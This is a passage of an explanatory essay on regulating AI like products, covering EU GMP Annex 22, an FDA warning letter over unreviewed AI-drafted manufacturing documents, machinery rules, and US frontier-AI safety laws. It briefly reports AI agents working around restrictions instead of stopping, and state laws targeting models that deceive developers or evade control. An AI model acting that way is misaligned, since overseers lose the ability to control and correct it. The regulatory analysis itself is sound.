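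Many commenters on the draft wanted the inspectors to drop the categorical ban. According to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), they favoured an approach based on how critical the use is, what the model is for, and what controls surround it. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the working group of European drug inspectors, told O'Connell (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters would consider such a change. The rule would then depend on a model's effect on patients and product quality, and on how well the manufacturer can reduce the risk.

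The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafters. According to its *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts whether guardrails can reliably stop fabricated data, how they can keep working when the model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from drug makers' or manufacturing professionals' associations. These speakers know the factories best, but many work for firms that want to use the technology. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

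The draft of Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA still expected a final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. The annex remained a draft in early November, so manufacturers have to apply the existing rules on computerised systems in Annex 11.

A rule based on the harm a model could do seems better than one based on whether its output varies, as long as the manufacturer can still measure the errors. The manufacturer can test a language model that sorts deviations into three risk classes in much the same way as the vial model, running each case several times. Acceptance criteria are much harder to set for a model that writes a production procedure, because nobody can list in advance everything it might leave out.

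### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, ran into that problem. It made homeopathic products, including ones labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators visited in October 2025, and FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, describes what they found.

The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had drafted its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which tell staff how to make and check each product. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with GMP. The company had also sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably gives the intended result. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that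 it had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

AI was only one of the company's problems. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had not adequately tested its ingredients. Its quality unit, the staff responsible under American law for approving or rejecting drugs, had not ensured that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. A company this careless might have broken the same rules even if it had copied its procedures from a textbook instead of using AI.

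Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The FDA told the company that if it resumed and used AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear everything the AI produced. The FDA also asked for a list of the discontinued drugs and an explanation of how Purolea would verify the products still on sale. Purolea had to confirm that it would act quickly on complaints or bad test results, for example by notifying customers or recalling products. The FDA advised the company, if it resumed production, to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation before trying to resolve its compliance status with the agency.

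Manufacturing Chemist describes the letter as probably the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a GMP violation. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports three earlier actions that mentioned AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action did not mean the agency opposed AI, and the letter supports this by setting terms for using AI.

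Human review would work only if the reviewer knew the rules. She could correct a wrong temperature in a procedure, but she would notice the missing validation step only if she already knew the law required it. Purolea's reply suggests that nobody there knew this. European law deals with this better by requiring a Qualified Person with specified training. American rules require suitably trained staff but have no direct equivalent of that role.

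### What the Machinery Regulation asks of machines that learn

GMP protects patients, while other laws protect people who work near filling lines or warehouse robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The EU wrote it partly because some newer machines depend less on operators and can learn new actions.

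Suppose a manufacturer sells a warehouse robot that learns faster routes as it works. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the software updates it already plans and the ways it intends the robot's behaviour to change. The warehouse owner may later modify the software in a way the manufacturer did not plan. This is a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protection. In that case the owner has to carry out a new safety assessment, much as a hospital that substantially modifies a diagnostic model can take on the provider's duties under the AI Act.

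Annex III of the Regulation sets out the detailed requirements for control systems. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and area of movement, however much it learns. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The robot could therefore learn a shorter route between two shelves, but it could not learn to save time by passing closer to people than the safety limit allows.

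Annex III also requires two logs. The first records data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function in such a machine, and the data must be kept for a year. The second records interventions and the versions of safety software installed, and it must cover five years from each installation. If a worker sues 18 months after an accident, an expert may be able to find out which version the robot was running but not what its sensors detected. Both logs are only for showing that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the Regulation doesn't give the injured worker a right to see them.

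Under the Regulation, a self-evolving machine must, where relevant, give operators understandable information about what it is about to do. Nobody has to approve individual movements, which would be impossible for a machine that has to brake within a fraction of a second. Autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop or restart them from a distance, or send them to a safe position. If that function is off, the machine must not run. These duties add to the ordinary rules on emergency stops.

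The European Parliament lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess before sale, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term covers more than many engineers assume. The term clearly covers a collision detector that keeps learning in the warehouse, but a detector that its developers trained and then froze is a harder case. An outside assessment would be useful for both, because the frozen detector also follows rules that nobody wrote and could fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet.

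### Moving machinery to another part of the AI Act

Until July 2026, the AI Act treated machinery like medical devices. AI that performed a safety function in a machine could be high-risk, and its maker would have had to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the Act's requirements. The European Union then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and these do not include the articles on logs, human oversight and corrective action.

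The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements, including logging and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products begin.

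The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI that a factory uses only for quality control unrelated to safety, so a camera that rejects crooked labels is outside the high-risk rules. AI whose failure would endanger health is still covered. The vial model is hard to classify because it does quality control but could injure a patient by missing a glass particle, though GMP applies to it either way.

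Manufacturers wanted the change because they feared having to certify one product twice. A company might have had to assess a collision detector under the AI Act and then assess the whole robot, including the detector, under the Machinery Regulation. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the change as a way to avoid this duplication. About 98% of firms in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals, and few of them can afford a separate department for each law. Engineers who already assess crushing and collision risks are also well placed to judge what happens when a detector fails.

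FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Industrial Safety Gap* criticises the 2026 amendments for leaving industrial AI without proper oversight until August 2028. This is overstated, because the EU postponed the duties for all AI in regulated products to that date, so machinery would have faced the same delay under Section A. The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning machines also start earlier, in January 2027.

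The move from Section A to Section B creates a risk after August 2028. Under Section A, the AI Act's duties would have applied automatically from that date. Under Section B, manufacturers will have no equivalent duties if the Commission's delegated acts are late, and the technical standards for the Act have already missed several deadlines. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, also notes that the effect of the move will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

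The requirements that the Commission must carry over do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers deployers. A factory that uses a learning robot would therefore have no duty under the Act to assign a competent person to oversee the robot or to keep the logs that the factory controls. European workplace law already requires employers to provide safe equipment and train the people who use it, but it was not written with learning machines in mind. The EU could close this gap by requiring employers to name someone who is competent to stop the robot and has the authority to keep it out of service.

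## The argument for regulating algorithms like products, and the objections

Drug, device and machinery laws apply to software only where it is part of something they already cover. Some lawyers and researchers want to go further and give automated decision systems in general the kind of duties that products have. No single author sets out the whole argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Automated decisions can do harm comparable to the harm that regulated products do.
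2. A regulator can identify the thing it regulates, such as a model version.
3. A named party controls that thing and can correct or withdraw it.
4. Inspectors can judge whether it is good enough.
5. The benefit of the duties exceeds their cost.

If all five premises are true, firms that build or use these systems should have duties like those of drug makers and food companies.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) is an early statement of the argument. Tutt, then a US Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain algorithms before anyone could sell them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were adequate measures against misuse. Most software would be exempt. Tutt sketched a scale from type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to type 4,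 a system that can repeatedly improve itself, and suggested regulating only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types.

Much of Tutt's argument is historical. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and sold the mixture without testing whether it was toxic. It killed over 100 people, many of them children. As the deaths mounted, the company tried to recover the bottles without saying they contained poison. The next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale. Tutt wants legislators to act on algorithms before a similar disaster. But the case supports requiring honest recalls at least as well as it supports requiring approval before sale.

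The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the comparison to foundation models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It interviewed 20 experts and compared these general-purpose models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, with the FDA's highest risk class of medical device. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous, and that developers should have to prove the models are safe before releasing them. The institute also drew on research on financial audit. Companies' own assessments, and audits by contractors they hire, tend to be worse than audits by accredited outsiders or governments, so the institute wants independent audits and a regulator that can examine the evidence directly.

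According to *Approval Regulation for Frontier AI* (2024), the AI researcher Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like regime to Congress, and a national advisory committee called for one part of such a regime, a system for reporting adverse events. Reporting, audit trails and shutdown arrangements burden developers less than approval does, because they need not hold back a release. An objection strong enough to rule out approval may therefore not rule out these measures.

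### Harm that nobody can pin down

A flawed lending model may only shift applicants' odds of approval, which makes its harm harder to identify than a poisoning. Suppose a lender's new model approves 58% of self-employed applicants, down from 61% under the old one. Out of 10,000 such applicants, 300 fewer get loans. The lender can rerun the applications to see whose result changed, but this won't show whose refusal was wrong.

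Drug regulators deal with statistical harm too. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors could seldom tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's heart attack, but the difference in rates was enough reason to act. A regulator could act on a credit model's error rates in the same way.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a heart attack is always bad, whereas many refusals are right. Before a regulator can call a lower approval rate a defect, the law has to define which differences between groups are acceptable. Tutt's sample standard for job-screening software bars a tool from underrepresenting any protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favours. That figure comes from American employment guidelines, and product law has no equivalent. In American lending, the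 CFPB has just removed the effects test that might have supplied a standard. The first premise is therefore sound for a missed stroke, but whether it holds for a refused loan depends on discrimination law.

### Models with no single intended use

The FDA judges a device against its intended use. A stroke detector has a single intended use, but a language model can draft letters and sort loan applications, and its developer cannot test every use. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that this limits the comparison between the two. It notes that regulators can approve software for dispensing many different drugs because they understand how it could hurt someone, but that they often do not know where a danger arises in a foundation model or how it spreads.

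In response, the institute proposes two checks. One regulator would examine the general model for dangers that arise wherever people use it, such as help with cyberattacks. The regulator for each sector would then examine risky applications built on the model. If a bank used a language model to sort loan applications, the lending regulator would examine how it performed on that task.

The sector check solves much of the problem, because the bank's system does have an intended use. The check on the general model is weaker. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute reviewed the available safety tests in 2024 and found that the tests alone could not show whether products built on these models are safe.

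Tutt would also let the agency approve an algorithm for one use only, such as driving on highways, and punish other uses. American drug law is looser, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. But doctors have training and a licence, and people who find a new use for a language model often have neither. A ban on unapproved uses would be fairly easy to enforce against a bank but almost impossible against millions of individuals.

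### Control that several firms share

Tutt himself raises the difficulty of assigning responsibility when an algorithm causes harm. A company may sell an algorithm's code, which buyers then modify for purposes its author never imagined. Another may sell only training data, and a third may sell a trading service in which a person has to confirm every trade. When something goes wrong, each can blame somebody else. Tutt sees this as a reason to have an agency, which could set standards for dividing liability among them.

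Food law makes each firm in a long supply chain responsible for its own step, so regulators don't have to find one party that controls the whole chain. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes something similar for AI. Developers, firms that use a model and platforms that host it would all have to restrict, suspend or retire the model if it proved harmful.

This works as long as the vendor runs the model or knows its customers, but it works badly once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers set in training) for anyone to download. A platform can take down the file, but the developer does not know who has copies and cannot switch them off. A regulator can still order a particular bank to stop using its copy, so duties on the user matter most for these models. A newer problem is that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may work around a restriction instead of stopping,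 as Anthropic reported of its own models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

### Whether inspectors can judge a model

Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars shows how much evidence an inspector might need. The developer would have to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. If the true rate were exactly 1.13, the chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be

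e^(−1.13 × *m*).

This falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.65, so the developer would need 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take more than five years to cover that distance. By then the developer would probably have replaced the software several times.

Frequent errors are much easier to measure. Tutt's limit for injuries is 80 per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the limit was met. A few thousand test cases can reveal the ordinary errors of a stroke detector or a credit model. Inspectors can therefore judge a good deal of medical and lending software, but they have the least evidence about rare disasters, which are the best reason for requiring approval.

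Regulation also requires inspectors. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator to have at least as much money as regulators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, while the nuclear regulator has about £90 million and 700 staff. Under its proposal, large developers would pay part of the cost through fees. The institute also warns that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may come to serve those companies' interests, so it wants governments to develop a pool of independent experts.

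Tutt thinks one federal agency could hire good people more easily than fifty states or ten separate regulators. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two regulators might treat it differently. He considered the CFPB the best available design because it had a single director and protection from political pressure. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, and the bureau has since reversed its position on discrimination in lending. If one agency had authority over all algorithms, a single change of leadership could alter the rules for hospitals, lenders and factories at once.

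In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, the law professor Nicholson Price suggests a way to manage with fewer inspectors. The FDA would require developers to disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals and insurers could also evaluate them. This suits hospitals, which choose their software and can stop using it. Disclosure would help loan applicants less, because the lender chooses the model.

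### Cost, small firms and paperwork

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large firm and a small one. If documenting and auditing a credit model costs €200,000 a year, a bank that decides 2 million applications pays 10 cents for each, while a lender that decides 10,000 pays €20. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high costs could reduce the number of developers and help companies that are already large. It suggests lighter rules and help with compliance for smaller companies with fewer users. The number of users is a better test than the vendor's size, because a small vendor can do great harm if fifty hospitals rely on its stroke detector.

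Regulators also find it hard to predict costs. The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail, for example, still costs nearly three times the original estimate.

Requiring approval also delays useful products. Suppose a new stroke detector would catch 90% of strokes instead of 80%, in hospitals that together see 1,000 stroke patients a month. Each month of review would then lead to 100 more missed strokes, so the review would be justified only if it prevented at least as much harm by keeping out bad products. Tutt replies to people who oppose regulation on principle that some form of it is inevitable, and that the choice is between slow, piecemeal rules and well-informed ones. Even if he is right, that does not show that the benefits of any particular duty outweigh its burdens. It is easier to justify requiring logs and a tested way to stop a system, because a developer can prepare both while building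 the product.

Firms can also produce excellent paperwork about a bad system. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the annual certificate on its trading controls less than five months before they failed. But enforcers can check a firm's conduct against a written commitment. California, New York and Illinois use this approach in their laws on advanced AI, which forbid large developers from breaking their own published safety plans or misleading people about them.

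### What three states have borrowed

These laws apply to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight.

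California's *SB 53* gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same 72-hour limit and adds a yearly audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
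|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

California's deadline is close to the one for American device makers, who must report a recall within 10 working days. New York also requires large developers to share the cost of the office that oversees them, which partly addresses the objection that regulators lack staff.

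The Illinois audit closely resembles a financial audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

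A financial auditor, however, compares a company's accounts with standards that somebody else wrote. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for frameworks and reports, including the requirement to follow its own framework. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. The Illinois provisions on frameworks are almost the same, so a developer could write a weak plan, follow it and pass the audit. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copies away, which would make the audit hard for anyone else to check.

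People disagree about whether enough competent auditors will exist by 2028. The technology trade group CCIA argued that there was no credible audit industry yet (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Didech, an Illinois lawmaker who supported the requirement, said that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work (Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Independent auditors may be harder to find than competent ones, because few developers are large enough to need an audit and a specialist firm that displeased one of them could lose much of its income. New York's legislators left an audit requirement out of the final version of their law (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

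Tutt predicted that state regulation would produce a checkerboard of conflicting standards. For frontier models, that prediction has so far been too gloomy, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws a patchwork. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit would meet the strictest deadline and the only audit requirement.

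### What the state laws leave out

None of these laws would help the plumber whose bank misread a blank field. An ordinary credit model is not general-purpose, and training one takes a tiny fraction of the computing power the definition requires. If the bank had built its system on a frontier model, the model's developer would be covered, but the mistaken refusal would not be a reportable incident. The bank could not use SR 26-2 for guidance either, because that document excludes generative AI.

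The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A million wrong refusals would not qualify, whatever their total cost.

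The laws also don't require developers to report many near misses. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to undermine its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model escapes control without deceiving the developer, and somebody stops it before it hurts anyone, the developer may not have to report it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended that developers disclose near misses. Food companies, by contrast, have to recall unsafe food even if nobody has fallen ill.

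The states borrowed reporting and auditing but not recall or shutdown. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The later SB 53 has no such requirement, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only annual, anonymised summaries. A recall notice for a medical device names the product and tells hospitals what to do, but a hospital that uses a frontier model might never learn from the state that the developer had reported an incident involving the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences reports will have in California. The state attorneys general handle most enforcement, although New York's oversight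 office can act, after a hearing, against a developer that does not file its disclosure statement or pay its share of the office's costs. None of the three laws gives the people harmed a right to sue.
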